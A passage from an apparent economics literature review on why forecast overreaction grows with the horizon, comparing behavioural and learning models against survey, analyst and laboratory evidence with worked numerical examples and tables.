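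Bordalo and colleagues reply that the inflation result may come from a single episode, when high inflation in the 1970s gave way to low inflation and high stock returns in the 1980s. They add that forecasts of next year's earnings barely predict returns, and don't predict them at all after controlling for LTG.

The two teams also disagree about what LTG means. Bordalo and colleagues say that their critics treated it as growth between years three and five, when it should be growth from now until three to five years ahead. With their definition, errors in LTG have a correlation of −0.27 with the price-dividend ratio, so earnings tend to disappoint when shares are expensive, though the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.077). The definition matters because a forecast that starts now includes the rebound after a recession, which a forecast that starts in year three mostly leaves out.

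They also disagree about the logic of the test. In their earlier paper *Real Cash Flow Expectations and Asset Prices* (2021), De la O and Myers call their condition both necessary and sufficient for forecast errors to explain the puzzles. Bordalo and colleagues say it is only sufficient, so LTG could fail the test and still help predict returns.

The disagreement with Nagel and Xu (2022) is narrower. Bordalo and colleagues report that Nagel and Xu found lower stock returns and higher forecasts of earnings growth after years of fast dividend growth. That fits a theory in which investors extrapolate from what they have lived through. Bordalo and colleagues object that past dividends could also affect returns by changing how much risk people accept, and that Nagel and Xu didn't connect expectations to forecast errors. They also argue that investors respond to news about the future that past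 dividends can't reflect, such as inventions.

In a regression with both variables, each predicted five-year returns. Past dividend growth alone explained 48% of the variation, and adding LTG raised this to 59%. LTG therefore seems to add some information, but past dividend growth, the simpler measure of past experience, is the stronger predictor.

### Booms and busts across countries

Excessive optimism could also affect the wider economy. Managers who expect fast growth may build factories and hire workers, then cut back when sales disappoint. According to Halperin and Mazlish, a companion paper by Bordalo, Gennaioli and others (2024) found that when expected long-term earnings growth rose in the United States, output and investment grew quickly for a short time and then slumped.

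Halperin and Mazlish looked for the same pattern in their many-country survey of economic forecasters, and found it for short-term expectations but not long-term ones. They compared forecasts of GDP growth for the current year and the next two with forecasts for years six to ten. When the short-term forecast had risen by one standard deviation over a year, GDP growth was 0.28 standard deviations higher in the same year, 0.34 higher in the next, and 0.32 lower the year after that. Investment growth followed a similar path. After a one-standard-deviation rise in the long-term forecast, GDP growth and investment growth each changed by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

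The estimated bust depends heavily on the 2008 crisis. When Halperin and Mazlish removed forecast changes from 2005 to 2007, the boom remained, but the later fall in GDP growth shrank from 0.32 to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that the crisis may be a prime example of the pattern, so removing it could hide a real effect. Even so, the data don't show that booms usually end in busts.

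Their results for stock markets differ between the United States and the wider group of 34 countries. These are the shares of the variation in returns that forecasts of GDP growth explain:

| Years forecast | US, 3-year returns | US, 5-year returns | 34 countries, 1-year returns | 34 countries, 5-year returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year and next two | 3.7% | 3.2% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Years six to ten | 23.8% | 11.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

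In the United States, long-term forecasts predict returns beyond one year better than short-term forecasts do, as Bordalo and colleagues found with earnings. Across the 34 countries, short-term forecasts predict returns better, and nearly all of their predictive power is for the first year. Halperin and Mazlish suggest that the errors in American long-term expectations may have correlated with later returns by chance.

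GDP forecasts aren't earnings forecasts, though, and the two may be more closely linked in the United States than elsewhere. A direct test would need LTG indexes for other countries. Until someone builds them, the American result could be a general feature of stock markets or the product of chance events in US history.

So the forecasts that overreact most may not be the ones that affect the economy most. A company deciding whether to hire this year probably cares more about next year's sales than about growth eight years from now.

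### Readings after 2020

Bordalo and colleagues plot market LTG up to December 2020, and Iachan and Riva's series ends in December 2022, so the research doesn't show whether analysts were unusually optimistic in 2025 or 2026. Iachan and Riva's series moves up and down without a clear trend in its last years.

A newer figure is comparable with past ones only if it is constructed in the same way. Iachan and Riva's index averages 13.5%, compared with 12.2% for Bordalo and colleagues' S&P 500 index, partly because it covers more companies and a longer period. A reading of 15.5% would be two standard deviations above average on the S&P 500 index but only about one on Iachan and Riva's.

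## Theories of why overreaction grows with the horizon

After good news about a company, analysts tend to raise their earnings forecast for next year too little and their forecast for five years ahead too much. A good theory has to explain both mistakes, and also why people in the laboratory overreacted even to a series with no persistence, where the latest value did not help predict the next one.

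Most theories assume that people make one of three mistakes. They may think news matters for longer than it does, exaggerate the news itself, or let it change their idea of what is normal.

### Three models compared

Suppose a series has been at its long-run mean of 0 and a shock then raises it to 1. Its persistence is 0.8, so the best forecast for h periods ahead is 0.8^h.

Someone who overestimates persistence uses the right formula with the wrong number. If she believes that the persistence is r, her forecast is:

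forecast of x(t+h) = r^h · x(t)

The café owner who thought that 90% of an unusual crowd would carry over to the next week made this mistake.

Diagnostic expectations exaggerate the news. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2024) illustrate this with hair colour in *Smooth Diagnostic Expectations*. Suppose 2% of all people have red hair and 10% of Irish people do (these numbers are invented). Learning that someone is Irish makes red hair five times as likely, so red hair comes easily to mind. The theory multiplies each updated probability by the factor by which the news changed it, raised to a power θ, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With θ = 1, the 10% chance of red hair becomes 38%.

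When the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, the same rule moves the whole forecast too far in the direction of the news:

forecast of x(t+h) = best forecast + θ · (best forecast − best forecast one period earlier)

Before the shock the best forecast was 0, so this forecaster predicts (1 + θ) · ρ^h.

In the model where news changes people's idea of what is normal, the forecaster knows the persistence but not the long-run mean. She lets the latest value count for a share w of her estimate of the mean:

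forecast of x(t+h) = ρ^h · x(t) + (1 − ρ^h) · w · x(t)

The last three columns of this table show the gap between each forecast and the right response, for a believed persistence of 0.9, a θ of 0.5 and a w of 0.25:

| Periods ahead | Right response | Overestimated persistence | Diagnostic expectations | Shifting long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
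| 10 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The values chosen for r, θ and w affect the size of the numbers but not how they change with the horizon. With overestimated persistence, the gap grows and then shrinks, as it did for the café owner. With diagnostic expectations, the forecast is always 1.5 times the right response, so the gap shrinks as the right response does. With a shifting long-run mean, the gap keeps growing towards 0.25, because a distant forecast is almost entirely a forecast of the mean.

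Overestimated persistence and a shifting mean are hard to tell apart at horizons of five or ten periods. They give very different forecasts at twenty, but few surveys collect forecasts far enough ahead for the effect of today's news to have nearly vanished.

### Why the latest value would affect the long-run mean

Afrouzi and colleagues explain the weight w by the effort it takes to recall the past. Their forecaster has just seen the latest value, so it is at the top of her mind, and her first guess is that the long-run mean equals it. She can improve this guess by recalling earlier values, and she does so until the extra accuracy is no longer worth the effort.

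The long-run mean makes up a share 1 − ρ^h of the forecast, so a mistake about it matters more at longer horizons. This gives her a reason to recall more when she forecasts further ahead. Her best choice leaves the latest value with this weight:

w = (K / (1 − ρ^h)²)^(1/(1+γ)), or 1 if that is smaller

K is larger when recall is harder or when the forecaster trusts her first guess more. γ describes how quickly recall gets harder as her estimate becomes more precise. If w is 1, she recalls nothing and forecasts the latest value at every horizon.

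The gap is w multiplied by 1 − ρ^h. When she does recall something, it equals:

gap = K^(1/(1+γ)) · (1 − ρ^h)^((γ−1)/(γ+1))

The gap grows with the horizon if γ is above 1 and stays the same if γ is exactly 1. If γ is below 1, the gap shrinks, because she puts so much more effort into distant forecasts that they become more accurate.

For example, suppose γ = 10, ρ = 0.8 and K is such that the first factor is 0.5. The latest value's weight in her estimate of the mean falls from 0.67 for a forecast one period ahead to 0.51 for ten periods ahead, because she thinks harder about the distant forecast. But the mean's share in the forecast rises from 20% to 89%, so the gap still grows from 0.13 to 0.46.

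The growth in overreaction therefore depends on how the cost of recall behaves, which nobody has measured separately. Afrouzi and colleagues set γ to 2 in their main version, but when they estimated it from the data, the best value was about 10. A γ close to 0, a common assumption in economic models of attention, fit somewhat worse because it produced too much overreaction for persistent series and too little for series that fade quickly.

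### What the experiments favour

This table compares the implied persistence of participants' one-period forecasts with the values from the formulas. It uses Afrouzi and colleagues' estimate of θ and a fixed weight of 0.55. The costly-recall column uses the γ and K from the example above.

| True persistence | Participants | Diagnostic, θ = 0.34 | Fixed weight on latest value | Costly recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
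| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Diagnostic expectations work well when persistence is 0.8 or more but fail badly below that. If a series has no persistence, the best forecast is always the mean, so news has no effect on it for people to exaggerate, yet participants overreacted most in that case.

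Older theories have the opposite problem. Under adaptive expectations, people move their forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest value, no matter how quickly changes in the series fade. Afrouzi and colleagues estimated this fraction at 0.83, which is far too high for a series with no persistence.

Both versions of the shifting mean produce forecasts close to the participants'. The version with a fixed weight fits nearly as well as the one in which recall takes effort, so these results give much more support to the idea that people misjudge the long-run mean than to any particular explanation of why they do.

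One-period forecasts alone can't show whether people misjudge the mean or the persistence. If ρ is 0.8 and w is 0.5, the forecast for the next period is 0.9 of the latest value, the same as if the forecaster believed that ρ was 0.9. Afrouzi and colleagues discuss a theory by Gabaix (2018) in which people mix the true persistence with a default value. If the default is 1, that theory gives the same one-period forecasts as a shifting mean for every series.

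The two theories make different predictions at longer horizons. Someone who believes the persistence is 0.9 puts a weight of 0.35 on the latest value when forecasting ten periods ahead, and 0.12 when forecasting twenty. For someone with a shifting mean, the weights are 0.55 and 0.51. Participants' long-range forecasts were much closer to the shifting-mean predictions, though Afrouzi and colleagues don't rule out that people also misjudge the persistence.

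### What surveys and prices favour

Based on their survey of economic forecasters, Halperin and Mazlish also think that beliefs about the long-run mean help explain the pattern. Overreaction was largest six to ten years ahead, but if forecasters only overestimated persistence, it should eventually fade at longer horizons.

This argument is stronger for series that fade quickly. With a yearly persistence of 0.8 and a believed persistence of 0.9, the gap peaks at about six years, so a survey that stops at ten years would hardly show the decline. With values of 0.3 and 0.5, the gap falls from 0.20 at one year to 0.03 at five. Growth rates usually fade fairly fast, so the argument seems reasonable for GDP, consumption and investment. It is weaker for inflation, which in some countries stays high for years.

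The slope of errors on revisions also depends on the units. In the original units, it reflects the ratio of the actual response to the right one, which grows with the horizon under both theories. In standard deviations, which Halperin and Mazlish use, it behaves more like the difference between the two responses. This helps their case against overestimated persistence, and also against the standard form of diagnostic expectations, where the difference shrinks with the horizon from the start.

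Estimates of θ also rise with the horizon. Afrouzi and colleagues found 0.34 for one-period forecasts in the laboratory. They report that studies of economic surveys, whose forecasts are mostly for about a year ahead, typically find about 0.5, and that studies of analysts' long-term growth forecasts find about 1. If people exaggerated all news by the same proportion, θ should not depend on the horizon. The forecasters and subjects differ between these studies, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

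The evidence on companies is more favourable to diagnostic expectations, because the difference in returns between companies with low and high long-term growth forecasts was larger among companies with more persistent earnings. Overreaction rises with persistence under diagnostic expectations (θ · ρ^h) but falls with persistence when it comes from a shifting mean (w · (1 − ρ^h)).

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics*, give a more general reason to prefer diagnostic expectations. Economists abandoned adaptive expectations in the 1970s partly because people in those models look only at the past. If a central bank credibly announces that it will end high inflation, people with adaptive expectations keep expecting high inflation until inflation falls. Diagnostic expectations start from the best forecast, so the announcement changes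 them at once, though by too much. Diagnostic expectations have less of an advantage over costly recall, where the forecaster also uses the true persistence.

The two theories are also compatible. Halperin and Mazlish note that diagnostic expectations produce overreaction that grows with the horizon if people exaggerate news about the long-run mean. A young company's first good years are evidence about how fast it can grow in the long run. If the evidence justifies raising the estimate of its normal growth by 2 points and analysts raise it by 4, their forecasts for next year will be only slightly too high, but their long-range forecasts will be almost 2 points too high. This seems to me the most natural interpretation of the long-term growth forecasts.

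Evidence about expected stock returns best fits the theory that investors overestimate persistence. Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus (2023) describe investors' mistake this way in *Excess Persistence in Return Expectations*, an earlier version of their study of forward expectations. But their surveys cover at most ten years, and over that period a shift in what investors think is a normal return would look much the same as overestimated persistence.

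### Why forecasts for next year move too little

All three models produce overreaction at every horizon, so none of them explains why the average forecast for the current year moves too little. A theory that explains both patterns needs a second mechanism that causes underreaction.

Angeletos and colleagues combine overestimated persistence with information that reaches different people at different times. Suppose that the series has risen to 1, its persistence is 0.8, and forecasters believe 0.9. On average they have noticed 70% of the rise. In a simplified version of the model, the average forecast is then 0.7 · 0.9^h:

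| Periods ahead | Right response | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The average forecast moves too little for the next period, by about the right amount for three periods ahead, and too much after that. Missing information reduces the movement by 30% at every horizon, whereas the mistake about persistence compounds with each further period.

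The same two forces explain delayed overshooting, where forecasts respond too little just after a shock and too much later on. This pattern depends on the time since the news arrived, not on the forecast horizon. Suppose forecasters have noticed half of the rise when it happens, three quarters a period later and seven eighths a period after that. Their forecasts for three periods ahead are 0.36, 0.44 and 0.41, while the right forecasts are 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33. The forecasts are too low at first because forecasters have noticed only half of the rise. They become too high as the news spreads because forecasters overestimate how long the rise will persist.

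Angeletos and colleagues found this pattern in forecasts of unemployment and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1968 to 2017. They also found separate evidence for each force. The forecasts implied more persistence than the actual series had, and one forecaster's revisions helped predict other forecasters' errors, as we would expect if each knows something the others don't.

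Halperin and Mazlish object that overreaction in this model fades at the longest horizons. Their objection concerns only the mistaken persistence, so the model could keep the slow spread of information and replace the mistaken persistence with a shifting long-run mean. If forecasters notice 70% of the news and give the latest value a weight of 0.25 when they estimate the mean, the average forecast is too low one period ahead (0.60, when the correct value is 0.80), slightly too high at five periods (0.35 against 0.33) and much too high at twenty (0.18 against 0.01). Afrouzi and colleagues extend their own model along these lines by adding noisy signals.

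*Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (Cai, 2025) shows that overshooting can occur without any delay in noticing news. Many economic variables rise for a while after a shock before they fall back. Suppose income goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 over five quarters, and forecasters always expect next quarter to be like this one. Their forecasts are too low by 1 while income rises and too high by 1 while it falls. These errors would look like underreaction followed by overreaction, although the forecasters followed the same rule throughout. Cai finds this habit in business forecasts of American output after sudden changes in the oil supply.

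In Cai's theory, people can't tell a temporary change from a lasting one. Someone who mistakes a temporary rise in income for a lasting one spends more, which raises other people's incomes and seems to confirm that the rise was lasting. Stock analysts who follow one company can't change its sales in this way, so this feedback matters mainly for forecasts of whole economies.

Inattention can also make forecasts overreact after a delay. *Inflation -- who cares?* (2021) simulates an economy in which people pay limited attention to inflation. Their forecasts respond too little to a shock for five or six periods and then too much. Because the data are simulated, they are not evidence that real people behave this way.

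Other theories attribute overreaction to imperfect memory. Afrouzi and colleagues describe one by da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in which people keep only a noisy summary of the past, so it makes sense for them to rely more on the latest value. They must decide what to remember before they see that value, whereas people in the costly-recall model decide how much of the past to look at after seeing it.

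*Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise* (Sung, 2024) adds imperfect attention to imperfect memory. Inattention makes people respond too little to new data, and poor memory makes them respond too much. New data are very informative about next quarter, so the right response is large, and only a very bad memory would push people beyond it. The right response is small for distant forecasts, so even a slightly unreliable memory is enough to cause overreaction. The model produces both underreaction and overreaction from a single limit on how much information people can process.

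Sung argues that memory limits matter even for professional forecasters, who can look up last year's GDP, because they combine a huge number of sources and can't go through all of them again for every forecast. They have to rely on accumulated impressions instead. This is plausible for economists who use judgment, but less so for those whose forecasts come mostly from a statistical model. When she estimated her model on forecasts of American output, the limit on attention was about 50% more severe than the one Coibion and Gorodnichenko found by assuming perfect memory. In her account, their estimate was lower because bad memory made forecasters look more attentive than they were.

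Some groups overreact even at short horizons, and theories that assume a fixed amount of inattention have to account for this. Using data from 1998 to 2012, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer report that chief financial officers' forecasts of their own companies' earnings for the next twelve months were too optimistic after profitable years and too pessimistic after bad ones. Finance chiefs probably learn about their own companies sooner than outside analysts do, so they have less reason to react slowly.

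### Uncertainty and weak signals

In the standard model of diagnostic expectations, people exaggerate news about next month and next decade by the same proportion. Bianchi and colleagues propose a version, called smooth diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate news less when it removes more uncertainty, and not at all when it removes all uncertainty.

When outcomes follow a bell curve, the hair-colour rule gives this strength:

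effective θ = θ · R / (1 + θ · (1 − R))

R is the remaining variance of a future value divided by the variance that remained one period earlier. In the earlier series with ρ = 0.8, learning this period's value removes 39% of the uncertainty about the next one, so R is 0.61. It removes less than half a percent of the uncertainty about the value ten periods ahead, so R is almost 1. With θ = 0.5, the effective θ rises from 0.26 at one period to 0.47 at five and 0.50 at ten.

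Overreaction therefore grows with the horizon as a proportion of the right response, but only up to the original θ, and mostly in the first few periods. The absolute gap still shrinks, from 0.20 at one period to 0.05 at ten. For a series with no persistence, the modified theory still predicts no overreaction. It improves on the standard version but doesn't produce the large overreaction at long horizons that the experiments found.

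Unlike the other theories, this model also explains overconfidence, because the same exaggeration narrows the range of outcomes people consider likely. In the example, they underestimate the variance of next period's value by about 16%.

A similar idea is that overreaction depends on the strength of the evidence. Halperin and Mazlish suggest that their results may be connected to work by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025). Its main finding, as Bianchi and colleagues summarise it, is that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. This would happen if people distinguished too little between weak and strong evidence, and so treated all of it as closer to medium strength than it is.

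Today's value is strong evidence about the next period but weak evidence about the distant future. Suppose a forecaster's response is halfway between the correct response and a typical response of 0.4. With ρ = 0.8, she responds by 0.60 at one period, where the correct response is 0.80, and by 0.25 at ten periods, where it is 0.11. The same rule therefore produces underreaction at short horizons and overreaction at long ones.

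If the typical response is 1 instead of 0.4, the formula becomes the one for a shifting long-run mean with a weight of 0.5. The two theories therefore differ mainly in whether people underreact when evidence is strong. Laboratory participants did not underreact when the series was a random walk, where the right response was 1 and theirs was 0.99. Professional forecasters do underreact at short horizons, but missing information could explain that too.

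### Ordinary news and extreme news

The theories so far treat a large piece of news as a bigger version of a small one. In *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022) found that analysts respond differently to the two. They compared the errors in 63,601 forecasts of companies' yearly sales growth from around the world with the latest revision to each forecast. Analysts underreacted when they made small or moderate revisions, as sales growth then tended to go beyond the new forecast in the direction of the revision. They overreacted when they made very large ones, and growth tended to fall short of the forecast after an upward revision and exceed it after a downward one. The pattern was similar in most industries and stronger for American companies.

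Larsen-Hallock and colleagues base their explanation on two kinds of change in sales growth. Some changes last for years and are usually moderate, while others are one-off events, such as a huge order, and can be enormous. Extreme growth probably reflects a one-off event, so a good forecaster should expect most of it to disappear. They assume that analysts instead carry the same fraction of every change into next year's forecast.

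Suppose unusual growth of 5 points should add 2.5 points to next year's forecast, and unusual growth of 50 points should add only 5. An analyst who always carries over 30% of unusual growth adds 1.5 points in the first case and 15 in the second. The 30% rule works fairly well on average, but it is too low for ordinary news and too high for extreme news.

They tested this explanation in several other ways. Extreme changes in sales growth are much more common than a bell curve would predict, even after adjusting for differences in volatility between companies. Share prices follow a similar pattern, since ordinary gains and losses tend to continue and extreme ones tend to reverse. The forecasts are averages across analysts, so differences in what analysts know may explain some of the underreaction to ordinary news, but they can't easily explain the overreaction to extreme news.

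The size of the news could account for part of the overreaction in long-term growth forecasts. The companies with the highest forecasts had usually just grown very fast, so their later disappointments may be due as much to extreme news as to long horizons. But the size of the news can't explain why analysts' one-year and five-year forecasts err in opposite directions, because both respond to the same news. Halperin and Mazlish also compare horizons within the same surveys, where forecasters have the same news whether they are predicting this year or the next decade.

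## Noise, learning and short samples as other explanations

These theories try to explain why forecasters overreact at long horizons. The main evidence of overreaction is a negative slope when forecast errors are regressed on forecast revisions, but this slope can also appear when people respond correctly to news. Their forecasts may contain random errors, they may still be learning how the economy works, or researchers may have too few outcomes to judge the forecasts by.

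### Random errors in forecasts

Suppose the best forecast of a country's growth ten years from now is always 2%, because today's news is irrelevant to it. At each survey, a forecaster reports either 1.9% or 2.1% at random. When she moves from 1.9% to 2.1%, the outcome is on average 0.1 percentage points below her new forecast, and when she moves back, it is on average 0.1 points above. Across all surveys, the slope of error on revision is −0.5. By the conversion 1/(1 + b), she reacts twice as strongly as she should, although none of the news was relevant.

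Real news weakens this effect, because it adds to the revisions without adding a predictable error:

slope = −(variance of random error) ÷ (variance of news + 2 · variance of random error)

Here the random error is always 0.1 points, and news moves the best forecast up or down by the amount shown:

| Effect of news on the best forecast | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −0.04 |
| 0.2 points | −0.17 |
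| 0.1 points | −0.33 |
| None | −0.50 |

Today's news usually matters less for distant years, so a forecaster who makes equally large random errors at every horizon will seem to overreact more the further ahead she looks. If her random errors also grow with the horizon, her apparent overreaction will rise even faster.

### Noise in analysts' earnings forecasts

De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, found that random errors, which they call noise, grow with the horizon in stock analysts' earnings forecasts. Noise, unlike bias, could not have been predicted from what the analyst knew. They conclude that the growth in noise can turn the slope from positive to negative at longer horizons even if analysts do not overreact.

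Their 2021 working paper measured the noise in the median forecasts of American companies' earnings per share one, two and three years ahead, for 1990 to 2020. They trained statistical models to make the same forecasts from company accounts and share prices. They then took the analysts' forecasts and the actual earnings and removed everything the models could predict from each. The rest of the forecast contains the analysts' private information and their noise, while the rest of the earnings contains the same private information and unforeseeable surprises. Only the private information is in both, so the covariance between the two remainders measures it, and the remaining variation in the forecasts is noise.

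These are the average estimates from seven statistical methods, as a percentage of average squared earnings (after dividing earnings by the share price):

| Years ahead | Noise | Bias | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Noise and bias make the analysts less accurate than the models, and private information makes them more accurate. Analysts were therefore much more accurate than the models at one year and much less accurate at three. At two and three years, they were also less accurate than a forecast of unchanged earnings. Fewer companies have three-year forecasts, and those tend to be larger and older, but noise still rose with the horizon when de Silva and Thesmar used the same companies throughout. Noise grows with the horizon in both this draft and the published version, but private information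 stays about the same in the draft and shrinks quickly in the published version.

The method assumes that analysts use their private information correctly. Suppose a conversation with a manager justifies moving a forecast by 10 cents, up or down, and the analyst always moves it by 20. She makes no random errors, yet the method would count half of the variation in her forecasts as noise. De Silva and Thesmar relaxed this assumption by making other strong ones, and found that analysts overreacted to private information at longer horizons. Noise still grew with the horizon, but less steeply. Some of the noise in the table is therefore probably overreaction.

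Noise and overreaction may also have the same cause. In the model that de Silva and Thesmar prefer, analysts combine the best forecast with a rough first guess that leans towards the latest earnings and contains random error. They rely more on the guess for distant years, when even the best forecast is not very accurate. If that is right, the slope exaggerates overreaction at long horizons, but analysts do overreact.

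### Tests that noise can't explain

The most useful tests compare forecast errors with something other than the forecasts. Bonaglia and colleagues compared them with past inflation and found that long-range inflation forecasts were too high after periods of high inflation. A forecaster's random mistakes are unrelated to past inflation, so they can't produce this result. For the same reason, random mistakes don't bias implied persistence, the laboratory measure.

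The evidence on long-term growth forecasts for individual companies is more mixed. If short-lived random errors, or noise, caused the negative slopes, revisions over three years should give a weaker slope than revisions over one year, because three years bring more real news while the random errors in the first and last forecasts are no larger. Bordalo and colleagues found the opposite for five-year growth. But in their test of dollar earnings five years ahead, the slope was much weaker for three-year revisions, as expected if noise were the cause. In that test, analysts underreacted in one-year forecasts and overreacted in five-year forecasts, so noise may explain some of the switch.

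Noise is also a problem for the surveys of expected stock returns. If a finance chief is slightly careless in answering about the next ten years, the error changes her forward return expectation but not the answer she will give next year. This makes her later expectations look less responsive to her earlier ones, which is the pattern seen in the surveys.

### Does agreement between forecasters rule out noise?

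Halperin and Mazlish argue that noise can't explain their results for GDP growth, inflation, consumption and investment, because forecasters in their survey don't disagree more about the distant future. Disagreement typically rises a little between the current year and the next and then falls. The average squared error is also about the same at six to ten years as for the current year. Earnings analysts, by contrast, disagree more at longer horizons.

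This defence is weaker than it seems, because noise doesn't have to grow with the horizon to make the slope more negative. As the example of the 2% growth forecast shows, it is enough that there is less real news about distant years. The comparison of squared errors doesn't help much either, because the longest forecasts are for a five-year average, and their errors could stay small even if noise had grown.

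Disagreement also reveals only the errors that forecasters don't share. If 20 economists base their long-run forecasts on the same official estimate of a country's growth, and that estimate is 0.3 points too high, their forecasts will agree closely but share the error. Averaging the forecasts removes most of the individual errors but none of the shared one, so shared errors are the main worry in a consensus forecast.

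Shared errors seem to be common among stock analysts. De Silva and Thesmar estimated how noise in the median forecast falls as more analysts cover a company. For one-year forecasts, it falls from 1.8% with one analyst to 0.4% with an unlimited number. For three-year forecasts, it falls only from 6.5% to 3.2%, so about half of the noise is shared. *Experts' earning forecasts* (2004) found that analysts' forecasts differed from actual earnings 3 to 10 times more than they differed from one another. Some of that gap comes from events no analyst could foresee, such as a factory fire, but it shows that close agreement is poor evidence of accuracy.

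A better defence is the other slope in Halperin and Mazlish's regression, the one on the earlier forecast. A random error in today's forecast is part of today's revision but not of the earlier forecast. If random errors lasted for only one survey, the slope on the earlier forecast should therefore be no larger in magnitude than the slope on the revision. It is about twice as large at every horizon from two years on (−0.44 against −0.21 at six to ten years), so short-lived noise can't be the main explanation. Errors that last for several surveys could be, for example if forecasters keep relying on the same mistaken official estimate. Their forecasts would then be too extreme, but not because they had overreacted to news.

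### Forecasters who are still learning

Between 1981 and 2019, professional forecasters' predictions of Treasury bill rates were too high on average. In slides from 2022, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson report that the average error grew steadily from 0.18 percentage points for forecasts one quarter ahead to 0.70 points for those four quarters ahead. These errors could have been corrected with hindsight, but a forecaster in 1985 didn't know that interest rates would keep falling for decades. She had good reason to think that some of the fall was temporary, and she gradually lowered her estimate of the normal rate as the declines persisted.

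In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) showed that forecasters who learn rationally can make all the main errors that economists have found in consensus forecasts. The simulated forecasters update their beliefs by the rules of probability, but don't know how much of a change in interest rates or GDP growth will last. Their forecasts are biased, one error helps to predict the next, and revisions predict errors. They learn very slowly because a few decades of data contain only a few long swings. In a 2022 draft, the three economists argued that slow learning is a more plausible explanation than inattention, since professional forecasters follow the data constantly.

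Learning can look like overreaction as well as underreaction. Suppose a country's growth jumps by one point, and the jump is equally likely to be permanent or to disappear soon. A rational forecaster raises the ten-year forecast by 0.5 points, which turns out to be 0.5 points too high if the jump disappears and 0.5 points too low if it lasts. Over many independent jumps these errors cancel out. But if researchers study a period in which most jumps happened to disappear, they will conclude that forecasters overreacted.

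Real forecasters seem to have trouble telling lasting changes from temporary ones. *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2025) studies individual forecasts of 16 American economic variables from 1998 to 2016, which looked up to 6–11 years ahead. Forecasters often revised their long-run forecasts along with their short-run ones. News about GDP, inflation, unemployment or interest rates also affected their long-run forecasts of other variables. Crump and colleagues explain this with a model in which forecasters see a series but can't tell how much of each surprise comes from its long-run trend.

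Suppose growth is one point higher than expected. A forecaster attributes 0.1 points to the trend and 0.4 points to the business cycle, whose effect halves each year, and treats the rest as a one-off. She should raise next year's forecast by 0.3 points and her ten-year forecast by 0.1. If only 0.05 points really came from the trend, her revision for next year is 20% too large, but her revision for ten years ahead is twice what it should be. The right amount to attribute to the trend depends on how often trends change, which is hard to estimate even from several decades of data.

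### Telling learning from bias

The strongest evidence against learning as a full explanation comes from the laboratory. Participants overreacted even though a simulated forecaster could learn the series almost perfectly from the same values alone.

Outside the laboratory, learning and bias should produce different patterns of error over time. If people learn, their errors should shrink with experience, and past errors shouldn't reliably predict future ones. Linnainmaa, Torous and Yae (2015) found that as companies get older, analysts' past errors become less useful for predicting their next ones, which is consistent with learning, but the predictability never disappears. They conclude that analysts learn some features of a company's earnings but not others.

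Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Impulse Responses*, followed successive forecasts of the same outcome to see how quickly people corrected themselves. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, when people overreacted in a forecast three quarters ahead, about 40% of the excess remained two quarters later. But about 25% of forecasters overreacted and had corrected none of the excess after two quarters, while about another 25% had corrected all of it. Over the years, forecasters moved closer to the rational benchmark, which is consistent with learning.

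Kelly and colleagues also reran the simulation code of Farmer and colleagues. They found it could reproduce even slow corrections, but its success depended critically on the forecasters' initial beliefs. The difference between learning and bias is therefore partly a matter of definition. A forecaster who starts out convinced that trends change often will respond rationally to each surprise, given that belief, and still revise her long-range forecasts too much for decades. In practice, her forecasts are hard to distinguish from those of someone with a biased belief about the long-run mean.

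Halperin and Mazlish compare each forecast with what is usual for the country, partly to avoid mistaking a constant error, such as the one for Treasury bills, for a reaction to news. But this doesn't remove errors that change as forecasters learn. Their better evidence is that the pattern appears in many countries even after they remove shocks common to all, and that past biases helped to correct later forecasts.

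Learning is a weaker explanation for forecasts of individual companies. An analyst in 2005 who was unsure whether a young company would keep growing could have looked at what had happened to hundreds of similar ones. Yet the stocks of companies with the highest growth forecasts did about as badly after 1997 as before.

### Forecasters with a fixed outlook

Some differences between forecasters have little to do with the latest news. Crump and colleagues ranked forecasters from most optimistic to most pessimistic at each horizon. The next-quarter ranking was only weakly related to the long-run ranking, but the ranking hardly changed among longer horizons. A forecaster who was optimistic about growth a few years ahead was usually also optimistic about the following decade. Each forecaster seems to have a view of what is normal, which dominates once the effects of current events have faded.

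Individual forecasters can also react too little. In a 2018 Boston Fed paper, Fuhrer examined individual answers to two surveys of professionals and one of American consumers. He found that people significantly underreacted to new information and seemed to stay close to the average of the series or some other familiar number. This conflicts with studies that find overreaction among individuals in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, one of the surveys Fuhrer used, and is a reason to doubt that overreaction is a fixed trait, even at short horizons.

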